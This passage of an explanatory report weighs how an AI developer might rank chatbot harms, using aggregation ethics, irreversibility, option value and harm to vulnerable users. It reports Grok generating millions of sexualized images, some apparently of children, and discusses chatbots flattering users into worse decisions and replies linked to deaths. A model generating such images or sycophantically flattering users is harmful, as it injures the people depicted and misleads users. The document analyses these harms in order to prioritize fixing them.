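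The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8 and classed about 65% as sexualized. From this it estimated that there were just over 3 million sexualized images, or roughly 11,400 an hour. Its definition covered men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. According to SpaceDaily, the center didn't say how many images lacked the consent of the person shown.

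The widely repeated figure of 23,000 sexualized images of children is an estimate from the same sample. The center found 101 such images, so each one represents about 230 in the total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026) presents the estimate as a minimum by writing "at least" 23,000 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

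None of these corrections changes the priority of this behavior. Suppose each sexualized image did only as much harm as one of B's passing illnesses, with a weight of 1,000. At the lower estimate of 1.8 million images in nine days, the weekly total would be about 1.4 billion, or 700 times A's. If only a tenth of the images lacked consent, the total would still be 70 times A's. This behavior would rank first under expected harm, a risk matrix or a severity-first rule.

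The case shows the danger of rating one image at a time. An average rating of 2 or 3 gives a sexualized picture of a child the same score as a picture of an adult in a swimsuit. A team that rated the worst images separately could have reacted without first grouping millions of images. A trigger based on rates would also have worked, since the number of images Grok posted rose about fourteenfold from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

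X restricted image creation to paying users on January 8 and blocked requests for revealing pictures of real people the following week. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13–14. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images.

### Harms that are doubtful or offset by benefits

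Multiplying a tiny harm by a huge number also multiplies any mistake about whether the harm is real. A falls below C if fewer than three-quarters of the 2 million flattered users actually make a worse decision, or if the benefits of encouragement offset more than a quarter of the harm. For example, someone whose chatbot is too enthusiastic about a business plan may make a slightly worse decision, but may also find the courage to apply for a loan.

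*Combating Disease Mongering* recounts that Rose raised a similar concern about his own approach. He called its balance of benefit and risk "worrisome" because each person has only a small chance of benefiting, while everyone is exposed to the side effects. Likewise, retraining a model to flatter less would change its tone for all users, including those a colder answer might hurt.

Researchers can test whether slight harms are real even if nobody can recognize them in a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues that sycophantic models made people less willing to repair relationships after a conflict. A developer could give half of a large group of users a less flattering version and compare how the two halves' decisions turn out. It should do this before committing months of work to A, and should count the benefits of flattery as well as the harm. User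 ratings can't settle the matter, because people tended to like the conversations in which they had come to believe something false.

### Crowding out a death

The other main worry is that a large number of mild harms will outrank a death. By the health figures, one early death equals 12.4 million slightly worse decisions, which A produces in about six weeks. A manager looking at a dashboard of totals could conclude that C can wait. Whether it is legitimate to add up small harms and weigh them against a death is a separate moral dispute.

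Part of the reply is that an alarm for widespread harms doesn't have to replace one for severe harms. In the chart that Gomez and colleagues tested, grouping gives widespread harms another way to reach level 4 without lowering the rating of any single severe incident. A developer can have both a severity gate for C and a ceiling for A. The developer then has to prioritize between them only when assigning engineering time, and the filter for C still comes first.

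Some people would go further and multiply A's weight because it reaches so many users. This makes crowding out more likely, and the case for it is weaker. The best argument is that mild harms can compound. Sharma and colleagues suggest that someone who repeatedly acts on distorted beliefs may gradually end up with a life that doesn't reflect their values. If 10 flattering conversations with one person do as much harm as 20 spread among different people, a fixed weight of 1 counts only half the damage.

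But mild harms compound only when they affect the same person repeatedly, which the number of people reached doesn't measure. If two million people are each flattered once, the harm doesn't compound, but if 20,000 people are each flattered 100 times, it may compound a great deal. The developer should raise the weight for repeated exposure, which it can measure per account, and otherwise count each mild harm once.

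## Counting irreversible harm for more

Someone who made a bad decision because a chatbot praised it can often change course, but a user's death after behavior C is permanent. To account for this difference, the developer could multiply the severity weight of irreversible harms, send them all for senior review whatever their rank, use irreversibility only to break ties, or act on such harms sooner without ranking them as worse.

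### Multiplying the weight or subtracting what can be repaired

If the developer doubles C's severity weight from 300,000 to 600,000, C's weekly total rises from 1.5 million to 3.0 million, above A's 2.0 million. Any multiplier above about 1.33 also ranks C above A. A team could therefore argue for a long time about whether 1.2 or 1.5 is right, and no measurement would settle it.

An alternative is to count only the harm that nobody can make good:

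lasting harm = frequency × severity weight × share that nobody can repair

Suppose the developer tells flattered users what happened, and this corrects 90% of the harm because most of them reconsider in time. A then does 200,000 units of lasting harm a week. On the health figures, all of C's weight comes from the 1 in 41 occurrences that end in a death, so C stays at 1.5 million and ranks first without a multiplier. C would still rank first if the developer corrected only slightly more than a quarter of A's harm.

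The developer can subtract this harm only if it sends the messages and they work. Some users will have signed a lease or left a job before the message arrives, so 90% may be optimistic. But a developer can test how many people change their decisions after a message, whereas no experiment could show that the right multiplier is 2.

Either method can change how engineers spend their second week. Under plain expected harm, they move to A, because a week on A would avert 100,000 units and another week on C would avert 75,000. If the developer doubles C's weight, they stay on C, because the second week there averts 150,000 units. They also stay on C if the developer counts only lasting harm, because a week on A then averts just 10,000.

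### A death's weight already includes its permanence

On the health scale, someone who dies 50 years early loses about 18,000 days. If doctors could revive that person after a week, the loss would be seven days. The scale therefore already gives the death about 2,600 times as much weight because it is permanent, and a team that doubles that weight for irreversibility counts permanence twice.

A multiplier is easier to justify when the severity rating ignores how long a harm lasts, for example if raters scored only how bad it was on the day, so the developer needs to know what the raters considered. Mekky and colleagues' severity tiers already reflect whether people can reverse the harm, so a multiplier would count irreversibility twice there too.

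The OECD guidance on responsible AI includes a table of factors with separate columns for scale and irremediability. Its example of an irremediable harm is a chatbot that recommends self-harm. The columns have no numbers, so whether a company counts irremediability twice depends on what it has already included under scale. The two are hard to separate. For example, the table lists explicit images made for blackmail under scale, although a victim may never get every copy deleted.

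### Every loss is irreversible in some sense

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that all losses are irreversible because time runs in one direction. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working can't get that afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska by five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. By this standard, A's users also suffer a permanent loss, and so does everyone who spends a week ill because of B. A multiplier for irreversibility would then apply to all three behaviors and leave the ranking unchanged.

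Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks that environmentalists who stress irreversibility have two ideas in mind. One is that keeping options open is worth some sacrifice when information is missing. The other is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from ordinary ones, though not infinitely bad. He writes that this second idea doesn't point to any particular policy, so a developer can't use it to choose a multiplier.

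Treating reversibility as a matter of degree avoids having to classify every harm as either reversible or irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, defines reversibility by how far the effects would fade if we stopped causing them and how far we could reverse them if we tried. The lasting-harm formula can express this degree as a share.

### Irreversibility as a gate

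Gomez and colleagues made irreversibility a separate criterion in their flowchart for escalating AI incidents. They found precedents in health, cybersecurity and finance, but no AI framework that used it as a separate criterion. They assess irreversibility in four layers, which cover roughly whether anyone can stop the harm from spreading (containment), regain control of the system (control restoration), return the technology to its earlier state (technical state restoration), and do the same for the people and institutions affected (societal state restoration).

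The layers are useful because a developer can reverse a software change without reversing its effects. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored the earlier model in about a day, but it couldn't undo decisions that users had already made. A filter or rollback might stop further cases of Behavior C, so the behavior could pass the first three layers and still fail the fourth.

As written, the criterion covers only permanent damage in one country that affects others, so a single death would not normally meet it. It's unclear whether irreversibility could escalate an incident by itself. Gomez and colleagues call it an independent dimension, but under their classification rule an incident escalates either if it meets an immediate trigger, such as help with a biological weapon, or if it is highly severe and needs international containment. In their tests, two Russian disinformation cases escalated partly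 because of irreversibility, along with pattern detection and cross-border spread. A developer that adopts this criterion should probably drop the cross-border condition.

They also give three conditions that together justify escalating before anyone has confirmed harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. C meets the first and third, because a user may act within hours and the developer sees the conversation but not what happens afterwards. Whether C meets the second depends on whether harm is assessed for a single conversation, which has about a 2% chance of ending in a death, or for the whole service, where C would cause about six deaths a year.

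OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses irreversibility to decide which dangerous capabilities the company should track most closely. Version 2, from April 2025, has five criteria, and a risk must meet all of them:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can track the capability that would lead to the harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
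- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A sudden harm can therefore qualify even if it is repairable, but a slow one must be irremediable. C is irremediable, but at six deaths a year it would take more than 300 years to kill 2,000 people, so it isn't severe enough to qualify. OpenAI handles harms below that threshold elsewhere in its safety work. Version 2 made AI self-improvement a tracked category, partly because the risk is potentially irremediable, and removed persuasion because its risks didn't fit the criteria.

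OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

### Breaking ties and meeting deadlines

A mistake usually does less harm if irreversibility is used only to break ties. When rough estimates rank A and C equally, the developer would start with C, because if that turns out to be wrong, it can still write to many of A's users later. The rule has a larger effect when the bands are wide. Two behaviors in the same cell of the five-band matrix can differ by a factor of 400 in expected harm, and a developer using the tie-breaker would ignore that difference.

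Irreversibility can also affect only the timing of a response. Suppose a message sent today would let enough of B's users see a doctor to prevent half of this week's illnesses, averting 500,000 units of harm, but next week would be too late. If sending it delays the filter for C by a day, the delay adds about 170,000 units of harm (1.2 million ÷ 7). The team should send the message first, even though C is more severe and has a higher total. The UN's Guiding Principles similarly give priority to harms that a delay would make impossible to remedy. Once a harm is beyond repair, a fast response no longer helps that victim but can still prevent further cases.

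### Option value

Economists have a more precise argument for caution about irreversible decisions. It goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year. In the basic version, someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, but preserving the land for now leaves both choices open until more is known about its value.

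An AI developer faces a similar decision if it plans to let people download its model, because it can't take the copies back. Suppose the release would do 1 million units of good a week, but there is a one in four chance that the model has a fault that would also do 3 million units of harm a week, for a net loss of 2 million. A week's investigation would show whether the fault exists. For simplicity, this example covers only two weeks.

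| Choice | Average in week 1 | Average in week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.25 million | 0.25 million | 0.5 million |
| Investigate, then release if there is no fault | 0 | 0.75 million | 0.75 million |

Releasing now does more good than harm on average (0.75 × 1.0 million − 0.25 × 2.0 million = 0.25 million a week), but waiting is still better. It gives up 0.25 million in the first week and gains 0.5 million in the second, because the developer can avoid the bad case. That gain of 0.5 million is the option value:

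option value = average result of choosing after learning − best average result of choosing before learning

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the value of keeping a choice open until more is known is never negative, because someone who has learned the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. The result depends on learning something by waiting, but not on disliking risk. Fisher admits that he has used the simpler method himself, which uses average future benefits and ignores what people will learn.

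There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about the forest's value. Option value could easily matter less than severity weights in ranking a chatbot's harmful behaviors too, since changing one weight can reverse the ranking.

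### Pausing a feature during an investigation

A developer can later switch off a feature that runs on its own servers, but not a downloadable model. Suppose such a feature has the same benefits and the same one-in-four chance of a fault as the model. If the developer leaves it on during the investigation, the developer gains 0.25 million on average in the first week and can still expect 0.75 million in the second, for a total of 1.0 million, compared with 0.75 million if it pauses the feature.

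Some of the harm in that first week might be irreversible, but the 3.0 million already includes it. The case for a pause here rests on ordinary expected harm, not option value. Pausing is better when the chance of a fault is above one in three, because the feature then does more harm than good in an average week.

Option value matters more when the alternative to a pause is permanent withdrawal. If the chance of a fault is 50%, leaving the feature on loses an average of 0.5 million a week, and permanent withdrawal gains nothing. A one-week pause gains 0.5 million on average, because the developer can restore the feature if it proves harmless. Option value could also favor a pause over leaving the feature on if another week of use would limit later choices, for example by making users so attached to the feature that removing it would hurt them.

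OpenAI now has a strict rule for pausing its own training and testing. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The rule calls for a pause even when the chance of danger is well below one in three, which is reasonable when a pause may delay work by only a few hours and nobody can get stolen data back.

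### When a pause does irreversible harm

Longer pauses can be expensive. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It reported that the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. In August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI prioritized the safety and alignment workloads because delaying them could leave later models less safe.

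Pausing a chatbot can also cause deaths. On the health figures, C leads to about one death every eight weeks. If the same chatbot persuades one person every eight weeks to get life-saving treatment they would otherwise have gone without, pausing it prevents no deaths on balance. People who die because the chatbot was unavailable are much harder to identify than those who die after a recorded conversation, so a developer is likely to undercount them.

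The OECD finds the same problem in climate policy, where waiting allows irreversible warming but acting means spending money that nobody can recover. Its guidance on AI suggests weighing a safety measure against the other risks it might create and the system's benefits. For C, that favors blocking the dangerous replies over switching off the chatbot.

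## Can many small harms outweigh one grave harm?

A developer that ranks by expected harm must accept that some number of slightly worse decisions is as bad as a death. A strict severity-first rule in effect denies this. Philosophers call this a question of aggregation, which means adding up harms to different people to compare the total with one person's harm. Their examples involve drugs, headaches and runaway trolleys, and they usually stipulate exactly who will suffer what, to separate the moral question from doubts about measurement.

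### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. Six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin to give all six an even chance of surviving, and he would do the same if saving David meant letting fifty people die instead of five.

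Taurek's argument starts from a case in which David owns the drug. David would do nothing wrong by taking it himself, and Taurek can't think of a reason that would persuade him to die so that five strangers could live. If David may save himself, then another owner who likes David may give him the drug. A duty to prevent the worse outcome wouldn't disappear just because the owner had a favorite. Taurek concludes that there is no such duty, and that five deaths are worse than one only from some particular person's point of view.

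He argues the same about pain. He writes that "suffering is not additive in this way" because many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) restates part of Taurek's argument with a choice between one stranger's life and another's arm. According to the argument, the second stranger may save his own arm and let the first die, and we ought to do whatever he ought to do, so it can't be true that we ought to save the life. Parfit asks whether there is a difference between him and us, and one obvious candidate is that the arm is his. Most people accept that we may give our own interests extra weight, but a bystander who won't lose an arm can't justify saving it that way. Taurek accepts that even a bystander may save the arm, which counts heavily against the argument.

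Suppose two of a chatbot's behaviors did the same grave harm, one to five people a week and the other to 500. Taurek's reasoning would give the developer no reason to address the second first. But he makes an exception for special obligations, such as an army doctor's duty to treat soldiers. A developer has obligations to all its users, so it resembles a doctor whose six patients are all soldiers. If those soldiers had agreed on a policy before any fell ill, without knowing who would need the larger dose, each would have wanted the doctor to save the larger group.

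### Scanlon's transmitter room

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example against aggregation in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait.

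Scanlon thinks they should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person can object only on their own behalf. No single viewer's objection to missing 15 minutes of football compares with Jones's objection to an hour of agony. If 100 million people are watching, though, their combined loss is about 2,850 years of viewing.

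Bertram doubts, perhaps not very seriously, that most people would turn off the match. One of his readers makes the better point that the rescue would save Jones from a harm, while the viewers would only miss a benefit. People who side with Jones may therefore be responding to that difference rather than to the size of each loss. Comparing behaviors A and C avoids this problem because flattered users do end up worse off.

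### From one death to ten billion headaches

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that a large enough number of mild headaches is worse than a death. He starts with the much weaker claim that some harms are worse than one headache but not worse than a large enough number of them. For example, mild headaches for billions of people are worse than one mildly sprained ankle. Enough sprained ankles are in turn worse than one broken ankle, and the comparisons continue through graver injuries until enough mutilations are worse than one death.

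The argument then depends on "worse than" being transitive, meaning that if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z. In a shortened version of the chain, if ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are worse than one death, then ten billion mild headaches are worse than one death.

The figure of 12.4 million slightly worse decisions for one early death comes from a similar chain of comparisons, first between death and passing illness, then between passing illness and a worse decision. Anyone who accepts both comparisons has to accept the total.

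One way to resist the argument is to deny a link in it by holding that some harm is worse than any number of slightly lesser harms. Death is the most likely candidate. But Norcross points out that one person's death would then be worse than every sentient being in the universe suffering severe mutilation.

Another way to avoid concluding that enough headaches outweigh a death is to give up transitivity. Norcross imagines a trolley driver who has to choose between killing one person, breaking a million people's legs and giving ten billion people a headache. Suppose the driver accepts that the broken legs are worse than the death and that the headaches are worse than the broken legs, but still thinks that the death is worse than the headaches. Then whatever the driver chooses, one of the other options would have been better.

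### Speed limits

Norcross also argues that most people already trade lives for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience. Few people think the government is obligated to impose one. Those who do would face the same question about a limit of 40 miles per hour, then 30, and then a ban on private cars.

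He examines eight possible differences between raising speed limits and killing someone to cure headaches, and rejects them all. One is that nobody knows in advance who will die because of a higher limit, but ignorance doesn't seem to excuse a killing. He imagines a governor who responds to a disaster in New York by having the few survivors killed. Killing them by dropping a hydrogen bomb on the city, so that nobody ever learned who they were, would be no better.

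The victims of a higher speed limit include children, pedestrians and people who die from the extra pollution, as well as drivers who may have accepted the risk. The headache case is also just as disturbing when it involves letting someone die, as a speed limit does, rather than killing them. In one version, Fred is carrying the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in the next town, and he passes a drowning baby while running to catch his train. Few people would find it acceptable for him to keep running, however large the town.

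Norcross is less convincing when he answers the objection that drivers also benefit from higher speed limits. He replies that we would still object to killing someone to cure other people's headaches if the victim also had a headache and got relief before she died. But she would get only brief relief in return for certain death, whereas a typical driver gets years of faster journeys in return for a small risk of death, which may be worth it.

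A developer that keeps its chatbot running makes this kind of trade. If C leads to about six deaths a year and most users gain only a little convenience from the chatbot, a developer that refused to let small benefits outweigh a death would have to shut it down, unless larger benefits, such as the lives it saves, justified keeping it.

### Harms too small to notice

Some of A's effects may be too slight for users to notice. Parfit gave the standard example of such harms in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the current running through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that one press makes, but after a thousand presses the victims are all in severe pain. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of the harm it does together with other acts, even if its own effect is imperceptible.

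The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar case. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He never feels any difference between neighboring settings, so he always takes the money. At 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0. Norcross replies that some of the steps must have made him worse off, whether or not he noticed, because otherwise he couldn't have gone from not screaming at 0 to screaming at 1,000.

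These examples are good evidence that unnoticed harms can be real. They give much less support to adding up harms across different people, because in both examples the increments fall on the same person, who ends up in agony. If A flatters two million people once each, nobody ends up in agony. Parfit's torturers are a closer match for a chatbot that flatters the same person every day.

### Counting only claims that are close enough

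Many people want to say that enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can, a view called limited aggregation. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Frances Kamm first outlined the view and Alex Voorhoeve developed it in detail. In one of Kamm's examples, a doctor can save only one of two people, and saving the second would also let the doctor cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives, because letting it decide would disrespect the person who dies.

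Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his version Aggregate Relevant Claims. It works as follows:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy all of them.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would benefit the person, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
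5. The right choice is the one that satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

The answer depends on what "strong enough" means in the fourth step. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with Which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) suggests that a weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it may permissibly help themselves instead of a stranger who has the strongest claim. For example, someone may save themselves from paraplegia and let a stranger die of an illness, although it would be admirable to do the opposite, but they may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

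The strongest claims in the chatbot example belong to the people who would die because of C. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a slightly worse decision, so A's harms don't count against C, whether there are 2 million of them a week or 2 billion. Avoiding a passing illness almost certainly doesn't justify letting a stranger die either, so C ranks first.

The order of A and B depends only on how their harms compare with each other. If it is permissible to avoid a slightly worse decision for oneself rather than spare a stranger a week of illness, A's harms can be weighed against B's, and A ranks second with 2.0 million to B's 1.0 million. If not, B ranks second.

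Some people might judge B's illness serious enough to count against C. In the example, C would still rank first, by 1.5 million to 1.0 million, but B would overtake it if it caused more than 1,500 illnesses a week. If B's illnesses don't count, C would stay first even if there were a million of them a week. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide yet whether they count, but it would if B became more common.

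Limited aggregation doesn't always rank mild conditions last. Voorhoeve points out that an untreated cold occasionally turns into a life-threatening lung infection, and in a large population this will happen to some people, who then have relevant claims. The same applies to A if a few flattering conversations end as badly as C. With five of those a week, A would rank equally with C, although the slightly worse decisions themselves would still add nothing to A's ranking.

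### What people answer when asked

Voorhoeve reports an online survey in which 532 people were asked whether there is any number of cases of paraplegia that we should prevent instead of saving one young adult's life. They were also asked the same question about mild, day-long headaches.

| Enough paraplegia can outweigh a death? | Enough headaches can? | View that fits | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
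| Yes | Yes | Full aggregation | 4.1% |
| Yes | No | Limited aggregation | 63.9% |
| No | No | Always help the worst off | 31.2% |
| No | Yes | None of these | 0.8% |

Most of the respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or members of a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve acknowledges that people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. We can therefore infer little about the general public from the exact shares. It is still striking that only about one respondent in 20 gave the answers that ranking by expected harm requires.

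Voorhoeve also cites a 1990 ranking of treatments by officials in Oregon for Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. They ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis, which outraged the public. Voorhoeve takes this as support for limited aggregation. But people who think that a death always comes first would have been just as angry, so the outrage counts against full aggregation without favoring either alternative.

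None of this evidence shows the popular view is correct. Norcross would say that the people who hold it also drive on fast roads and don't campaign for lower speed limits.

### Rankings that shift when the list changes

The philosopher John Halstead argued in *The Numbers Always Count* (2016) that limited aggregation is ad hoc because it combines two incompatible theories and just happens to give the answers people like. Voorhoeve replies that the principle and our judgements about cases support each other, as they do elsewhere in ethics. He also gives the principle a separate rationale, which is that if even the person with the headache should put the stranger's life first, nobody's point of view supports curing the headache.

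Critics including Norcross, Parfit and Halstead have also objected, more seriously, that the ranking of two options can depend on a third that nobody chooses. Suppose that B causes 1,800 illnesses a week, and that A's harms count against B's and B's count against C's, but A's don't count against C's. While the team knows only about A and B, it starts with A, because A's harms total 2.0 million and B's total 1.8 million. Then someone discovers C, which puts a life at stake, so A's harms no longer count. B's 1.8 million exceeds C's 1.5 million, so the team switches from A to B. It makes this switch out of respect for the people who might die, but the switch does nothing for them.

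Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality contains the same pattern. Suppose you have a spare room but decide not to take in an asylum seeker because you would rather live alone, as you are entitled to. Then an old friend asks to stay, as you once promised he could. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to take in the asylum seeker. If you have to share your home anyway, you might prefer to do the greater good, in which case the promise has changed what you do even though you don't keep it.

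This is a good reply to the charge that such choices are irrational. In practice, though, a team that ranks this way can't settle the order of any two behaviors until it knows the whole list, and developers keep discovering new behaviors.

In 2018, Joe Horton raised a further problem, which he called a fatal dilemma for limited aggregation. Hart (2024) explains the dilemma in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* using hospital wards and four levels of harm: losing a finger, losing a limb, paraplegia and death. Hart assumes that two harms at one level equal one harm at the next level up, and that a harm counts only against harms up to two levels above it.

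In a hypothetical hospital that can help only one ward, Ward A has one dying man and Ward B has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. Under limited aggregation, fingers don't count against a life, so the hospital should help Ward A. Then 100 people who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward A, and five arrive in Ward B. Some versions of limited aggregation now match the five limbs against the life and the 1,000 fingers against the 100 limbs. The example assumes that four limbs matter as much as a life and 200 fingers as much as 100 limbs, so Ward B has the stronger claim in both comparisons. The hospital would therefore switch to Ward B, even though Ward A gained far more patients. Hart agrees that this result is devastating, but only for versions that match claims in this way, which he thinks philosophers should abandon.

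The other half of the dilemma affects every version. Suppose the hospital faces two separate choices:

- **One life or five limbs:** it saves the limbs.
- **100 cases of paraplegia or 1,000 fingers:** it saves the fingers, since 400 would be enough to match the paraplegia.

If the hospital makes both choices at once, with the life and the paraplegia on one side and the limbs and fingers on the other, it has to save the life and prevent the paraplegia to avoid the absurd result with the wards. Yet the life and the paraplegia each lose when the hospital makes the original choices separately. They also win if the hospital instead weighs the life against the fingers and the paraplegia against the limbs.

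Hart argues that we can accept this result, because things often have a different value in combination. A bookend is worth more with its partner, and a football team of better individual players can lose to one that plays well together. But football players affect one another on the pitch, and it's less clear how patients in separate wards do. An AI developer could fix one set of behaviors if two teams worked from separate lists, and a different set if a single team worked from the combined list. Fixed severity weights don't have this problem. A developer that prefers limited aggregation should at least rank all its behaviors together.

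Other philosophers are still revising the rule. For example, Liao and Lim (2024) propose a threshold-based version in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*.

### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

In most of these examples, everyone knows who will suffer. The chatbot's developer can predict that C will lead to about six deaths a year, but not who will die. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge such choices by each person's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view) or by what eventually happens to the people who are harmed (the *ex post* view).

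Johann Frick defended the use of prospects in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children would die, but Frick thinks choosing the second vaccine is permissible because it offers each child the better prospect. If doctors could tell from the children's genes which 1,000 would die, those children would have a decisive objection, and he would choose the first vaccine.

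Kowalczyk states a principle that supports this approach: we shouldn't choose an option if another available option offers everyone affected a better prospect. If all the chatbot's users face the same risks, this principle favors fixing A before C, because each conversation carries more expected harm from A than from C, and so everyone gains more from removing A.

Limited aggregation can therefore put either behavior first, depending on whether a developer judges harms by outcomes or by prospects. Some people will die because of C, and A's slight harms don't count against a death, so C ranks first if outcomes are what matter. But the chance that a conversation leads to a death this way is about 1 in 820 million, so nobody has a strong claim to a fix for C when harms are judged by prospects. A's harms then count, and A ranks first. Two developers could agree on every figure and accept limited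 aggregation, yet still disagree about the order.

It also matters whether the developer can identify the victims. Suppose C's five weekly harms fell on five known users with a rare condition, whom the model was almost certain to harm gravely. The expected harm would be the same, but C would move to the top of a ranking based on prospects.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) uses risk to give a shorter argument for full aggregation, with only two steps. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. It is also better for five million people to run that risk than for them all to have a headache for a day. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

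A defender of limited aggregation can reject one of the links, depending on how they treat risk. Someone who judges by prospects can reject the first, because a one-in-a-million risk gives nobody as strong a claim as the person who would otherwise die. Someone who judges by outcomes can reject the second, because about five people would die to spare others a headache. Rejecting the second link is harder to reconcile with everyday choices, since most people would accept a tiny risk to get rid of a day-long headache.

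Judging by prospects also causes problems when decisions are repeated. Suppose each of a million small changes to a chatbot spares many users a slight harm but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death. Each change looks acceptable alone, but together they cause one death on average. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) responds to a later argument of Horton's about risk and multiple decisions by showing that the same conflict arises without risk. He attributes the conflict to certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together, and he rejects those principles. A developer could avoid much of the problem by judging a year's changes as one policy.

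Ranking behaviors by prospects also gives a developer a reason not to investigate. While the developer doesn't know who is at risk from C, it can treat the danger as a tiny one that all users share. But someone in crisis faces a far higher risk from C than someone asking for a recipe. Once the developer takes that into account, fixing A first no longer gives everyone the better prospect, and Kowalczyk's principle doesn't settle which to fix first.

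## Do averages hide harm to vulnerable users?

Behavior C harms someone in 1 of every 20 million conversations on average, but hardly any user faces exactly that risk. Suppose 150,000 of the week's 100 million conversations are with people in crisis, and all five harms fall on them. Their rate is 1 in 30,000, and everyone else's is zero. The average is a sum over the two groups:

average rate = sum, over groups, of (share of conversations × rate in the group)

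Here that is 0.0015 × 1/30,000 + 0.9985 × 0, or 1 in 20 million.

Critics of multiplying frequency by severity object that it neglects people in crisis, because their conversations are averaged with millions about recipes and emails. With a weight of 300,000, C does 10 units of expected harm in each crisis conversation. If flattery is equally common everywhere, A does 0.02 units there, so C's expected harm to someone in crisis is 500 times A's.

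The total still includes the harm to vulnerable users. At 10 units each, 150,000 conversations a week add up to 1.5 million units, so the breakdown doesn't change C's place in the ranking, but it does affect decisions that depend on the rate. A developer that ignored anything rarer than 1 in a million would dismiss C based on its average rate, but not its rate among people in crisis. An average can also mislead if the people who scored severity had a typical user in mind.

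### Scoring the same answer for different users

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety score depends on who is asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 48 questions about health and money, such as how to start saving or how to tell whether drinking has become a problem. The questions drew on real Reddit posts but contained no personal details.

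People with postgraduate degrees and self-reported experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile gave 14 facts about the client, including income, debt, health and technical literacy. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse. The researchers kept three profiles per vulnerability level for each of eight themes.

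Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, scored the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It rated the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of the answer's safeguards, then combined the ratings using fixed rules. It scored each answer once for an unspecified user and again with a client's profile in its instructions.

| Topic and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
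|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
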